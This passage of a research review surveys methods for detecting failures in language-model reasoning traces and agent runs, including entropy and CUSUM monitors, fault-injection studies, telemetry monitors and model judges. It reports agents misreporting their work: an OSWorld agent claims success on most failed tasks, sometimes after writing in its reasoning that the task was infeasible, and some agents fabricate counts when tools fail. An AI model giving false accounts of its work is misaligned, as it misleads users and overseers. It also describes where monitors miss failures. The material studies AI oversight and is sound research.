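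*Hidden Error Awareness* found a similar contrast in activations. For Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between the scores of right and wrong traces was largest at the first step (0.41). For Qwen2.5-7B, it grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as the reasoning continued. The Qwen2.5-3B pattern could appear if the scores only reflected how hard each question was, even if the model had not yet committed to an answer. Thoria and colleagues can't rule this out for most of their results either, because they sampled one trace per question.

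They drew 15 answers per question from three models on GPQA to compare their features with self-consistency, which treats agreement between samples as a sign of correctness. Agreement had a PR-AUC of about 0.78 across the three models, and the uncertainty features had about 0.42. Agreement did better even though they had classed one of the models as committed, and agreement should be a poor signal for a committed model that repeats the same wrong answer. Combining agreement with the uncertainty features added 0.026 to 0.045, with confidence intervals that included zero.

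A few hundred tokens often gave nearly as much information as the full trace, which is more useful for building a monitor than the two classes are. The classes describe a whole combination of model and dataset, so an operator can't use them to determine whether the current trace has committed to a wrong answer.

### Does a sudden shift in the probabilities matter?

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, looked for moments when a model "loses the thread". Their instability signal at token *t* is

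I_t = D_t + λH_t,

where H_t is the entropy of the next-token distribution p_t and D_t is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_t and p_{t−1}. If *m* is the average of the two distributions, then

D_t = ½KL(p_t ‖ m) + ½KL(p_{t−1} ‖ m),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D_t is zero when the distribution hasn't changed and reaches ln 2 when the two have no tokens in common. Chen and colleagues set λ to 1 and scored each trace by its highest I_t.

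With six Llama and Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, this score had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.71 on the full GSM8K test set and 0.57 to 0.68 on HotpotQA. They compared it with simpler scores on 300 GSM8K problems using Llama-3.2-1B:

| Score for each trace | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Highest I_t | 0.657 |
| Highest I_t, after shuffling the order of the distributions | 0.652 |
| Highest entropy | 0.650 |
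| Highest D_t | 0.511 |

Entropy therefore accounts for nearly all of the score's performance. The shift between successive distributions is close to useless alone, and shuffling the tokens, which destroys any real sequence of shifts, barely changes the result. With 300 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the first row is 0.55 to 0.76, so the study can't rule out a small benefit from the shift. But it gives little evidence that the score detects a change of course rather than a moment of high uncertainty.

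Chen and colleagues also argue that the timing of the peak matters, because a model has time to recover from an early one. In a separate run of 100 traces, the model answered correctly in 46% of traces with a peak in the first quarter and 14% of those with a peak in the second half. The late-peak group had only 14 traces, two of them correct, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 2% to 43%. An exact test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.04.

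The relative position of a peak also depends on the length of the trace, which is unknown until the trace ends. When Chen and colleagues considered only the first 50 tokens, accuracy was 54% for peaks in the first quarter of that window, 47% for the second quarter and 28% for the second half. This makes an effect of timing more plausible, although all the figures come from the same 100 traces and one small model. Even so, a live monitor can't identify an early peak as the highest until the window is complete.

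On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, the signal reversed. Llama-3.2-1B got only about 8 of 300 answers right under the study's scoring, and the traces for those correct answers had some of the highest peaks in the signal, giving an AUROC of 0.054. Most of the wrong answers were confident, so an alarm on high entropy would have stopped the few successful traces and let most of the failures continue.

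### Checking and backtracking in logic problems

In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) used only the text of reasoning traces, because token probabilities aren't always available. They asked models whether a logical formula was satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes the formula true. A program can verify the answer, and the difficulty is easy to adjust. For the main comparisons, they chose difficulty levels at which each model solved 30–90% of the problems.

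Sourav and Balwani used simple text rules to assign each sentence a role, such as planning, assigning values, verifying clauses or backtracking. From the sequence of roles, they computed the share of each role, how often the trace returned to a recent pattern (the cycle rate), and how varied the next role was (the transition entropy). They computed these features on the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each trace and on the full trace. They set the alarm thresholds using correct traces from half of the problems and tested them on the other half.

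| Model | Wrong traces flagged before the answer | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 80.2% | 23 sentences |
| OLMo2-13B | 78.2% | 17.5 sentences |
| Llama3-70B | 35.7% | 0 sentences |

Without false-alarm rates, these figures are weak evidence that the monitor works. A monitor that flagged a random 80% of all traces would match the recall for Llama3-8B. The timing of the alarms also suggests that many were close to random. Llama3-8B's wrong traces averaged about 40 sentences and began their final answer around sentence 31, so a lead time of 23 sentences puts a typical alarm near sentence 8. But the score's AUROC rose above chance only near the end of the trace. Sourav and Balwani acknowledge that a practical evaluation would need false-alarm rates and a comparison with simple baselines such as length.

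Their main description of failure, "premature verification collapse", depends heavily on comparing different models. On the same problems, wrong traces by Llama3-8B were shorter, more repetitive and more focused on verification than correct traces by Qwen3-14B. Most of these differences shrink or reverse when each model's wrong traces are set against its own correct ones:

| Feature | Llama3-8B wrong minus Qwen3-14B right | Llama3-8B wrong minus right | OLMo2-13B wrong minus right |
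|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | −19.9 | −0.4 | −4.2 |
| Share of verification | +0.12 | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.07 |
| Share of backtracking | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Cycle rate | +0.11 | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.09 |
| Transition entropy | −0.27 | −0.02 | +0.10 |

The "collapse" is therefore mostly a difference in style between Llama and Qwen. OLMo's wrong traces were less repetitive and more varied than its correct ones. Only backtracking was consistently more frequent in wrong traces, including those of Llama3-70B, and the difference was less than one sentence per trace. Sourav and Balwani ran 18 of these within-model tests. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, only the backtracking differences for Llama3-70B and OLMo2-13B remain significant.

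The Llama and OLMo models failed differently on formulas with no solution. They often checked candidate assignments instead of looking for a contradiction, then claimed to have found a solution. Features from the full trace, excluding those related to the answer, separated these failures from correct proofs with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.91. The AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57 when only the sentences before the answer were used. The features can therefore help explain these failures afterwards, but they give little warning.

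This diagnosis suggested a remedy. When Sourav and Balwani told Llama3-70B to search for contradictions, its accuracy on a set of these formulas rose from 13% to 85%, compared with 10% after a generic request to try again. However, the successful prompt also said that the formula might be unsatisfiable, and every formula in the test was, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from the hint.

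### Using CUSUM to stop when the answer has settled

CUSUM can also detect a good change, the point at which a model has settled on an answer and could stop reasoning. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. After every 128 tokens, their program prompts the model for a final answer, records the average entropy of the answer's tokens, and lets the reasoning continue. The program uses 100 earlier traces to estimate how this entropy is distributed before and after a model settles on an answer, and it ends the reasoning when the CUSUM total reaches a threshold *h*.

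A false alarm here cuts the reasoning off while the answer is still unreliable, and delay wastes tokens on an answer that has already settled. Xu and colleagues compared CUSUM with DEER, which stops at the first confident answer, and Dynasor, which stops when the answer repeats. The averages below cover three models, the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations, and GPQA:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
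|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 64.3% | 13,814 |
| CUSUM | 63.1% | 12,413 |
| DEER | 59.8% | 12,558 |
| Dynasor | 58.7% | 12,608 |

CUSUM saved about 10% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, while the other methods lost much more accuracy for similar savings. Accumulating evidence seems to help because the entropy often falls briefly and then rises again, as it did in 63% of the traces by a 7-billion-parameter model on the 2025 examination. On those traces, DEER lowered accuracy by 14.6 points and CUSUM by only 1.5. The exact figures are doubtful because accuracy with full reasoning averages about 62% in this breakdown but is 41% in the main results for the same model and examination.

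The frequent reversals also cast doubt on the claim that reasoning moves abruptly from an uncertain phase to a confident one. Xu and colleagues aligned the traces at each one's sharpest fall in entropy before averaging them, which would produce a sudden drop in the average even if entropy rose and fell repeatedly in most traces.

The thresholds Xu and colleagues used are another sign that the simple CUSUM model doesn't fit. They tuned *h* on 100 problems and chose 35, 65 and 125 for the three models. If the CUSUM assumptions held, a threshold of 35 would give, on average, one false alarm in more than 10¹⁵ steps. They say they wanted a safety margin because accuracy keeps improving for about 20 steps after the entropy falls. Neighbouring steps also repeat much of the same evidence, which probably inflates the CUSUM total. With thresholds this high, the formula *h*/D predicts delays of 40 to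 95 steps, or roughly 5,000 to 12,000 tokens.

A trace can settle on a wrong answer, so low entropy doesn't show that the trace is healthy. Among traces that settled on a right answer, stopping early saved 13% of the tokens and made 4% of the answers wrong. Among those that settled on a wrong answer, it saved 20% of the tokens. Settling later was correlated with lower accuracy (−0.26 to −0.45). Difficulty probably explains part of this, because traces settled about a third of the way through on easy problems and just over halfway through on hard ones.

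Xu and colleagues also used the final CUSUM total to weight votes among several traces for the same problem. With 64 traces per problem, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2025 examination by 3.3 points over ordinary voting. The examination has 30 problems, so the gain is one more correct answer.

### Trace length and what the text reflects

Wrong traces are often longer than right ones. In the early-stopping study, traces that settled on a wrong answer averaged 19,210 tokens without early stopping, compared with 7,516 for those that settled on a right one. Length alone can make a peak score predict failure, because a longer trace has more chances to reach a high value. A longer healthy run has more chances of a false alarm for the same reason.

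Limiting a detector to a fixed number of tokens keeps it from using the length of the trace. When Chen and colleagues used only the first 50 tokens, the AUROC on the full GSM8K test set fell by 0.06 to 0.09. The drop may come partly from losing real evidence in later tokens and partly from removing the effect of length. Thoria and colleagues tried to control for length by removing any text after the final answer, but this leaves differences in the length of the reasoning itself.

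Fixed windows can also change which traces a study compares. In *Temporal Predictors*, the number of traces fell from 1,500 at 4 tokens to 566 at 512 because the shorter ones had ended. Beyond 256 tokens, most of the remaining traces were wrong. AUROC declined with longer prefixes, but the paper attributes this to the changing sample rather than a weaker signal.

Scoring a fixed percentage of each trace keeps every trace in the sample, but a live monitor can't tell when a trace has reached 25%. The first quarter of a longer trace also contains more text, which gives the score indirect information about length. *Geometric Signatures* checked its results with a fixed prefix of 64 tokens and still found AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.88, so its early signal doesn't depend on this length information, though it could still reflect difficulty.

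The written reasoning may also differ from the computation that produces the answer. Thoria and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers could read a model's final answer from its activations well before the model wrote it. If that is common, the "commitment point" may mark where a choice first affects the text, some time after the model made it. An outcome label can't show whether the model made the choice at that point or earlier.

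*Hidden Error Awareness* looks for this kind of hidden signal by comparing a classifier that uses activations to one that uses word frequencies in the first step. But word frequencies ignore word order and most of the argument, so a careful reader might find errors in the text that the word-frequency classifier misses.

Sourav and Balwani point out that a monitor can predict failures from a trace's text without assuming that the text describes the model's real computation. The prediction only has to hold on new traces. But this makes the monitor vulnerable to changes in how the model writes. Training that makes reasoning look more careful could remove the backtracking that their monitor relies on without changing the number of wrong answers.

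## Experiments with faults injected into agent runs

Experimenters can create a known onset of failure in an agent run by injecting a fault. A program placed between the agent and its tools can return an error, a wrong number or an irrelevant document at a chosen step. The experimenter then treats that step as the onset and measures the detection delay from it. Outcome labels don't allow this measurement because they don't record when a run went wrong.

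In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) injected faults into agent runs to measure how much a monitor that needs very little compute can catch. Judging every step with a second model can cost more than running the agent, whereas Dubey's monitor takes about 200 microseconds per step and learns only from healthy runs. Separately, the paper tests rolling flagged runs back and retrying them.

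### How the monitor works

At each step, the monitor records telemetry in several channels, such as the type of action, error flags, the length of the output and a numerical summary of its meaning. An echo-state network then predicts the telemetry of the next step. In its simplest form, such a network computes

h_t = tanh(A h_{t−1} + B x_t) and x̂_{t+1} = C h_t,

where x_t is the telemetry at step *t*, x̂_{t+1} is the prediction for the next step, and h_t is a memory of the run so far. The matrices A and B are random and stay fixed. Training only fits C, by linear regression on healthy runs, which is fast and needs little data.

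Surprise is the gap between the prediction and what actually happens. Each channel has its own CUSUM, which adds up surprise beyond a normal allowance. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest of these totals passes a threshold.

Dubey sets the threshold by ranking the highest totals from healthy runs, as described earlier for calibration sets, because surprise isn't a log-likelihood ratio and the theory's threshold of ln γ doesn't apply. Each of these totals covers every channel and every step, so the threshold allows for the monitor's many chances to raise a false alarm. Dubey requires at least 15 healthy runs. With only 15, the lowest limit on the false-alarm rate that the ranking argument can guarantee is 1/16, or 6.25%, so a 5% budget would be only a target.

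### What the 71% detection rate covers

Dubey collected 2,823 runs from three agent frameworks, using three small open models (Qwen2.5 7B and 3B, and Llama 3.1 8B) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to the paper's abstract, the monitor detected 71% of failures on these runs at an allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, with an AUROC of 0.872.

Those figures appear to come from the paper's simulator study, which reports 70.7% detection, false alarms on 4.4% of healthy runs and the same AUROC of 0.872, averaged over five random seeds. The simulator doesn't use a language model. It generates the telemetry directly, with a designed signature for each type of fault, and Dubey states that no claim about deployment rests on it. The 71% is therefore evidence that the monitor can recover patterns deliberately put into the data, but it doesn't measure the detection rate for real agents.

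Dubey also compared the network with a detector that has no memory. This detector scores each step by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the step lies from the average healthy step, allowing for the usual spread and correlation of the features. Of 1,002 runs with injected faults, the network caught 645, the memoryless detector caught 429, and both missed 300. Averaged over the datasets, however, their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.802 for the network and 0.807 for the memoryless detector. A learned combination of the two reached 0.826. Its main advantage is that it never does very badly, since its detection rate was still, on average, 14 percentage points below that of the better detector on each dataset.

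The type of fault matters a lot. This table covers combined monitors on 874 injected runs, with and without nine extra features that examine the content of tool results, such as whether a retrieved document is relevant:

| Fault | Telemetry only | With content features, shared false-alarm budget | With content features, separate gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the agent's behaviour (561 runs) | 74% | 73% | 79% |
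| Changes only the content (313 runs) | 27% | 45% | 58% |

The shared budget is the fairer comparison, because a separate gate can add false alarms. Even with the extra features, a wrong number in the right format can't be detected from telemetry without something to compare it with.

A sudden change of goal is relatively easy to detect: detection rates were 66–86% on four of the five sets of real agent runs. No monitor based on surprise detected gradual drift, presumably because each step looks normal given the step before. Removing token probabilities changed the AUROC by less than 0.001, so operators whose provider doesn't expose them lose almost nothing.

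### Memory helps only if the run continues

Dubey's central finding is that the network's advantage over the memoryless detector is larger when the run continues longer after the onset. The advantage was 0.09 when at most three steps followed the onset and 0.40 when nine or more did.

CUSUM theory predicts this. If the run ends three steps after the fault, little evidence has accumulated, and the best chance of detecting the fault is a single step that looks very strange. Dubey's learned combination adapts in the same way, putting 99% of its weight on the memoryless detector in the dataset with the shortest horizons and only 38% in the one with the longest.

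The finding helps predict where a monitor with memory is worth having. In the airline and retail tasks mentioned earlier, the labelled error usually came near the end of the run, so memory would add little. The coding runs in *Failure as a Process* look more promising because the decisive error tended to come early, although the first outward sign typically came several steps later. If telemetry shows nothing unusual before that sign, CUSUM has nothing to accumulate until then, and the useful horizon is shorter than the distance from the onset to the end of the run.

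There are two reasons for caution about the 0.40 gain. First, the largest gains may rest mostly on simulated telemetry. Dubey describes the sets of real agent runs as short-horizon, and used the simulator partly because it can place an onset at any distance from the end. Second, the gain is largest when the monitor has had time to wait. The extra failures it catches seven or eight steps after the onset count towards recall, but the agent may already have done the damage.

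### New models and other people's data

A monitor's baseline for normal behavior in one model may not apply to another. Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B on matched tasks. The AUROC was 0.527, close to chance. Recalibrating on healthy Llama runs raised it to 0.885, so the Llama runs did contain evidence of failure and only the baseline was wrong. Applying the Qwen2.5 7B monitor to Qwen2.5 3B also gave a chance-level result, but recalibration raised the AUROC only to 0.556, so the smaller model's failures may be hard to detect this way.

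Dubey concludes that the healthy runs must come from the exact conditions of deployment, including the same tools and sampling temperature (the randomness in choosing each token). Any update to the model would therefore require recalibration.

The monitor's rankings held up better on data from other groups. Without retraining, it had an AUROC of 0.779 on ATBench and 0.745 on AFTraj-2K, a set of runs built for an early-warning system called AgentForesight. It's not obvious why the monitor transferred to these datasets but not between models.

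However, at the 5% false-alarm budget, the monitor detected only 4.8% of the failures in AFTraj-2K, about as many as flagging a random 5% of runs would catch. If healthy and failing runs had normally distributed scores with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.745 would correspond to about 24% detection at that budget. The actual scores must separate the two groups mainly in the middle of the range, while the highest scores are similar for healthy and failing runs. Despite its AUROC, the monitor is therefore of little use to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms.

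Dubey argues that this failure was predictable from the effect of remaining steps. That may be right, but AFTraj-2K also differs from the training runs in its models and tasks, and one dataset isn't enough to separate these explanations.

### Failures that nobody injected

Dubey ran 30 tasks at a high sampling temperature without injecting faults, and 11 of them failed. In seven, the agent stopped before finishing. In three it made up a count, and in one it blended retrieved material into a claim that the sources didn't support.

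The telemetry monitors caught one of the three made-up counts. Their AUROC over all the natural failures was 0.31–0.42, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. With 11 failures and 19 healthy runs, the standard error is about 0.11, so the monitors may be no worse than guessing, but these results are very hard to reconcile with an AUROC near 0.87. An agent that quits early also produces no further steps, so a monitor that accumulates evidence across steps has nothing more to add.

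The monitor also interrupted 36% of healthy runs, even after calibration on runs at the same temperature. A second experiment, with its analysis fixed in advance, had the same false-alarm rate. It produced only two possible hallucinations in 55 runs, fewer than the ten Dubey had set as the minimum for drawing any conclusion. A particular kind of failure can occur naturally so rarely that a study needs hundreds of runs to draw conclusions about it, which is a large part of the appeal of injecting faults.

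### Checks that need no calibration

Some failures don't need a statistical monitor. Dubey wrote three short checks that use only the record of the run:

- The total check recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results that the agent received.
- The coverage check confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires.
- The format check tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can actually return.

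On the same runs, the checks did much better than the telemetry monitor:

| Method | Failures caught, temperature 0.2 | False alarms | Failures caught, temperature 0.9 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 | 40% | 6 of 38 |
| Total check | 60% | 0 of 63 | 65% | 0 of 38 |
| Total and coverage checks | 96% | 0 of 63 | 96% | 0 of 38 |

Dubey had written the checks after reading failures from the lower-temperature runs, so the results on those runs are biased in the checks' favor. On 120 new runs, with the checks unchanged, the total check caught 54% of failures and the two checks together caught 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. That puts the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate at about 4.6%. The checks also caught all 110 failures by Llama 3.1 8B without adjustment. Only ten of the Llama runs succeeded, so the absence of false alarms there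 is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate.

The abstract also reports no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs, but this figure is for the format check alone. That check flagged 46% of runs with corrupted context, 44% of loops and none of the other injected faults. When it raised an alarm, the alarm came within one step of the onset in 215 of 218 cases.

The total check can run only after the agent has answered, so it gives no lead time. It can stop a wrong answer from reaching the user, but the work that produced it has already been wasted. The coverage check needs someone to specify which calls a task requires, which is easy for Dubey's test tasks and probably impossible for a request like "fix this bug".

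Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built similar checks in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, and one of their examples shows another limit. A file read returned only half the rows of a sales table, without any error. The agent added them up and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. A check that recomputes the total from the rows the agent received would also get $32,000 and pass the answer.

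### A second model as judge

A language model that reads the run could in principle notice such things. To save money, Dubey proposed calling this judge only when the telemetry looked suspicious. Dubey first simulated this with a judge assumed to detect 90% of faults and wrongly flag 2% of healthy cases. In the simulation, the system kept 82% of the detections that judging every step would give, with 8% of the calls.

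Dubey then tested a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts. It detected 54.8% of faults and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy cases. When the simulation used these rates, the system still avoided most of the calls but kept only 43% of the detections. If the judge's mistakes were independent, a 5.2% false-alarm rate at each call would interrupt 41% of healthy ten-step runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old, cheap model, and a current one would probably do better.

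The judge and the telemetry monitor miss different faults. The judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift, including the kind that surprise-based monitors can miss. It caught only 18% of corrupted-context cases, where the format check does better. This is a good reason to combine methods, as long as the operator counts the false alarms of the whole system.

Other judges show a similar pattern. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind Who&When) injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications and asked models to name the fault from the finished record. The best of the five models, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right fault in 24.8% of cases, compared with 9% expected from guessing. Its top three guesses included the right fault for 24 of 25 tool errors, but for only 4 of 25 corrupted outputs and 1 of 25 cases where a safety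 check had wrongly let a request through.

Naming a fault is harder than raising an alarm, so these figures don't measure recall. But the same model listed the right answer for only 2 of 25 loops, even though each of those records contained at least three identical calls and the summary it read included a count of them. A few lines of code that checked for repeated calls would have found all 25 loops.

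Judging the final answer isn't easy either. In an early version of their system, Kaynar and colleagues used a model to check whether each answer was made up. The model rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. Kaynar and colleagues later replaced most of this step with code.

### An injected fault is not always a failure

Detection rates on injected faults are hard to interpret because many of the faults do no harm. Kaynar and colleagues gave four agents 30 tasks with real files and databases, and scheduled nine types of fault. In 118 of 2,100 runs the fault never occurred, because the agent didn't make the call that would have triggered it. In 84 of the 307 runs where a truncated result was supposed to mislead the agent, the truncation changed nothing. Overall, the agents still gave the right answer in 45.6% of runs.

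*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compares fault-free runs with each other, which most such studies do not do. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task left the software environment in the same final state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout, a renamed parameter or a corrupted value matched a fault-free run 59–60% of the time, which is within normal variation. Only removing a tool made a clear difference, lowering the match rate to 39.9%. Kraishan compared only the state of the environment, so a corrupted value could still have changed what the agent told the user.

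If a benchmark counts every run with an injected fault as a failure, it scores a monitor that does not flag a harmless fault as having missed a failure. It also credits a monitor with a detection for interrupting a run that would have succeeded. A fair test requires checking the outcome of each run as well as whether the fault occurred.

Failure may not begin at the step where the fault is injected, either. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates the step where false information arrives from the step where the agent first relies on it. In one of its faults, a tool falsely reports that it has changed a flight booking. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In the other runs, the agent generally had a chance to look the booking up again, and an alarm would interrupt an agent that was handling the problem by itself.

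Automatic detectors often failed to distinguish runs where the agent relied on a fault from runs where the fault was merely present. One method, which learns rules from clean database states and flags violations, raised no alarms on 40 clean runs but flagged 29 of 32 runs where the agent never relied on the fault. The best method for locating the step where the agent first relied on the fault found the exact step in 51% of cases.

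Sometimes nothing in the record of a run shows that the agent's information is false. In 57 of the 101 runs where an agent relied on the false booking report, it never received any information that contradicted the report. Across all four of He and colleagues' faults, the same best method recognised reliance on false information in 90–93% of cases when contradicting evidence appeared somewhere in the run, but in only 9% when it never did. To get the missing evidence, a monitor would need to look up the booking itself instead of only reading the record.

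### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Experimenters choose which faults to inject, and their mix may be very different from the mix in practice. *DataTrace* (2026) compared injected faults in data pipelines with ten real incidents and found no fault types in common (a total variation distance of 1). Almost all the real incidents were logic mistakes that produced no error message. Ten incidents is a small sample, but the natural failures in Dubey's runs were also mostly silent.

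Monitors detect some faults much better than others, so their overall detection rate depends on the mix of faults. Dubey's telemetry-only monitor caught 74% of faults that changed behaviour and 27% of those that changed only content. It would catch about 50% of an even mix. If nine tenths of real failures changed only content, it would catch about 32%.

Faults that produce explicit errors are also the ones that agents handle best without help. In Kraishan's experiment, agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of runs but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%, and they reported problems in 26.8% of cases where nothing was wrong. Adding an instruction to check each result made no difference. Kaynar and colleagues found that truncated data led to a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs, more than any other fault, whereas the agent usually reported a locked file.

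Repetition may even be a sign that the agent has detected a problem. When a tool kept failing and the agent retried the same call three or more times, 7.0% of runs ended in a made-up answer, compared with 20.7% when it retried at most once. Most runs with repeated retries ended with the agent reporting that it couldn't get the data. A telemetry monitor that detects loops well would save time on these runs, but it would miss many of the runs where the user ends up believing something false.

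Benchmark designers can make this bias worse by requiring every injected fault to leave a visible trace. Zhang and colleagues compared each faulty run with a clean one and repaired the injection if the expected signal was missing. This makes the labels reliable but excludes the faults that would be hardest to detect.

Injected faults may still be good enough for comparing detectors. In *DataTrace*, three OpenAI models ranked in the same order at finding the cause of injected faults and of real ones, though two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six. The two stronger models did considerably better on the real incidents than on the injected faults, so injected faults aren't always the easier test.

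## Studies of agents failing on their own

Experimenters know when an injected fault begins, but operators mostly face failures that nobody planned. Several teams have therefore let agents work through benchmark tasks and studied the failures that happened naturally. In most of these studies, the researchers know which runs failed but not when each one went wrong, so they usually report lead time instead of detection delay.

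### False claims of success

The easiest failure signal to collect would be the agent's own report of whether it succeeded. Kumar and colleagues examined such reports on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications such as spreadsheets, image editors and web browsers. Their agent used one model, qwen3.7-plus, in three roles: checking whether the task was possible, writing a plan, and operating the computer for up to 100 steps. The agent fully solved 290 of 361 tasks. Of the 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim that the task was done, six ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped one. The agent never used its command for declaring failure.

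The agent also claimed success in 267 of the 290 successful runs. Treating a missing claim as a sign of failure would therefore catch 10% of failures and wrongly flag 8% of successes, for an AUROC of about 0.51. The claims were least reliable on long runs, with 88% correct within ten steps but only 41% after fifty.

The instructions probably contributed to this, since the agent was told to declare failure only after an unrecoverable error and not to question the feasibility check. That check wrongly passed seven impossible tasks. In four of them, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was infeasible and then claimed success.

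Kumar and colleagues also ran a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on the same tasks. Only 45% of its success claims were true, but it declared failure 142 times. They conclude that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble, but the step limit may explain the declared failures instead. The weaker agent claimed success in 214 runs and reached the limit in 147, which together make 361, so nearly all the declared failures seem to come from runs that hit the limit. The software may have added some of those failure labels automatically.

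### What CURA measures

CURA, the monitor that Kumar and colleagues built, ignores these claims and watches the agent's behaviour. At each step it computes six signals:

- the share of the last ten steps whose reasoning contains a phrase such as "not working" or "different approach"
- the number of tokens the agent wrote
- how unusual the step's duration, reasoning length, output length and effect on the screen are for that type of action
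- how far the next screen differs from a prediction based on successful runs
- how widely the agent's visits are spread over different screens
- how little the current screen differs from earlier ones

CURA standardises each signal and adds them to get a step score. It subtracts 0.5 from this score and feeds the result into a CUSUM, with a threshold set on successful runs by Learn-then-Test. The results on the main set of runs were:

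| False-alarm budget per run | Successful runs flagged | Failures caught | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

At the 10% budget, CURA caught 30 failures and interrupted 19 successful runs, so 61% of its alarms were correct. If only 5% of runs failed, and CURA caught the same share of failures and interrupted the same share of successful runs, about 25% of its alarms would be correct.

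The median lead time falls from 42 steps to 19 as the budget grows, even though a lower threshold can only make the alarm come earlier in any given run. The median falls because the looser monitor also catches shorter failures, which have less time left. The median failed run lasted only 23 steps, so more than half of the failures were too short to give 31 steps of warning. The 31-step figure describes the long failures that CURA is good at catching, and it doesn't measure how soon after the onset the alarm came.

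### Is the monitor just measuring length?

Failed runs had a median of 23 steps, compared with 10 for successful runs. A monitor could therefore appear to detect failure when it is only detecting run length.

Kumar and colleagues checked this by scoring whole runs. The total number of output tokens had an AUROC of 0.802, and a composite of eight signals, including token count and run length, reached 0.828. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.10), and it disappeared when they reselected and refitted the signals within each training split. A version of the composite without token or step counts reached 0.808, but it still included the most unusual step in each run, which also depends on length.

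Length doesn't explain everything, since failed runs contained 3.5 remarks about changing approach for every ten model calls, compared with 1.1 in successful runs. Length may also be a symptom of failure, because an agent that has gone wrong often keeps trying, or it may just mean that the task was big.

A run's final length isn't available during live monitoring, so it is more useful to compare alarms that use only the run so far. Kumar and colleagues calibrated two simple alternatives by the same procedure. One was a CUSUM on the token count alone, and the other raised an alarm when the run reached a fixed number of steps.

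| Monitor | Failures caught, 5% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURA, on held-out runs | 24% | 41% | 56% |
| Token-count CUSUM | 27% | 34% | 38% |
| Fixed number of steps | 18% | 34% | 47% |

The fixed limit for the 10% budget was 40 steps. A timer set to that limit catches a third of the failures, which makes it a strong baseline for CURA, a monitor with an image encoder and six signals. CURA's advantage at this budget is about five failures out of 71, which could be due to chance. At the 20% budget, it caught about 13 more failures than the token count and seven more than the timer. The comparison is slightly unfair to CURA because Kumar and colleagues evaluated the two baselines on the same successful runs they used to set the baselines' thresholds. The extra signals probably help, but it's hard to say how much from one set of 71 failures.

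Failure was also partly predictable before anything could have gone wrong. Signals from the feasibility check, such as how much the model wrote while investigating, predicted it with an AUROC of 0.69 before the planner started. Adding the plan raised this to 0.74, and adding the first 15 steps raised it to 0.81. As with reasoning traces, the early signals are more likely to reflect the difficulty of the task than the onset of a failure. Part of the later gain also reflects run length, since more than half of the successful runs had finished by step 15.

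### Failures that look like normal work

CURA caught 17 of the 28 failures on tasks that involved several applications, but only 13 of the other 43. It caught two of nine in the web browser and none of the five in the word processor and the media player. In the runs it missed, the agent typically took a few ordinary-looking steps, got the task wrong and said that it had finished.

One document-editing task shows why more behavioural signals might not help. The agent made a plan based on wrong assumptions about the required style, then carried it out correctly. The result would have scored 0.29, but the same agent scored 0.99 when Kumar and colleagues gave it the right content. Nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs, so to detect the failure, a monitor would have had to read the plan and know what the user wanted.

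CURA also raised false alarms more often on multi-application tasks. It flagged seven of the 65 successful runs there, or 11%, while its overall false-alarm rate was well under the 10% budget. Its success on these tasks may therefore come partly from raising alarms more readily.

The calibration didn't transfer to a different planner. When Claude Opus 5 wrote the plans, the unchanged monitor's AUROC fell to 0.72 and its false-alarm rate tripled. For the weaker UI-TARS agent, the full composite wasn't useful even after refitting. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.784, and adding the other behavioural and visual signals lowered it to 0.768.

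### Learning from how runs end

CURA needs only successful runs to set its alarm threshold, whereas *PrefixGuard* learns directly from failures. It converts each step into a record with fixed fields, such as the tool, its arguments and the result. A small network then assigns each record to one of 16 or 32 learned event types, and a recurrent network estimates the risk of failure from the sequence of events.

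The training labels come from the outcome. For a run of T steps, the label at step *t* is 1 if the run fails and at most H steps remain:

p_t = 1 if the run fails and t ≥ T − H, and 0 otherwise.

These labels are easy to produce because nobody has to find the onset, but they reward the monitor for recognising that a failing run is about to end. If an agent makes its decisive error 20 steps before the end and H is 3, a monitor that raises the alarm immediately is marked wrong for the next 16 steps, because an alarm counts as correct only within H steps of the end.

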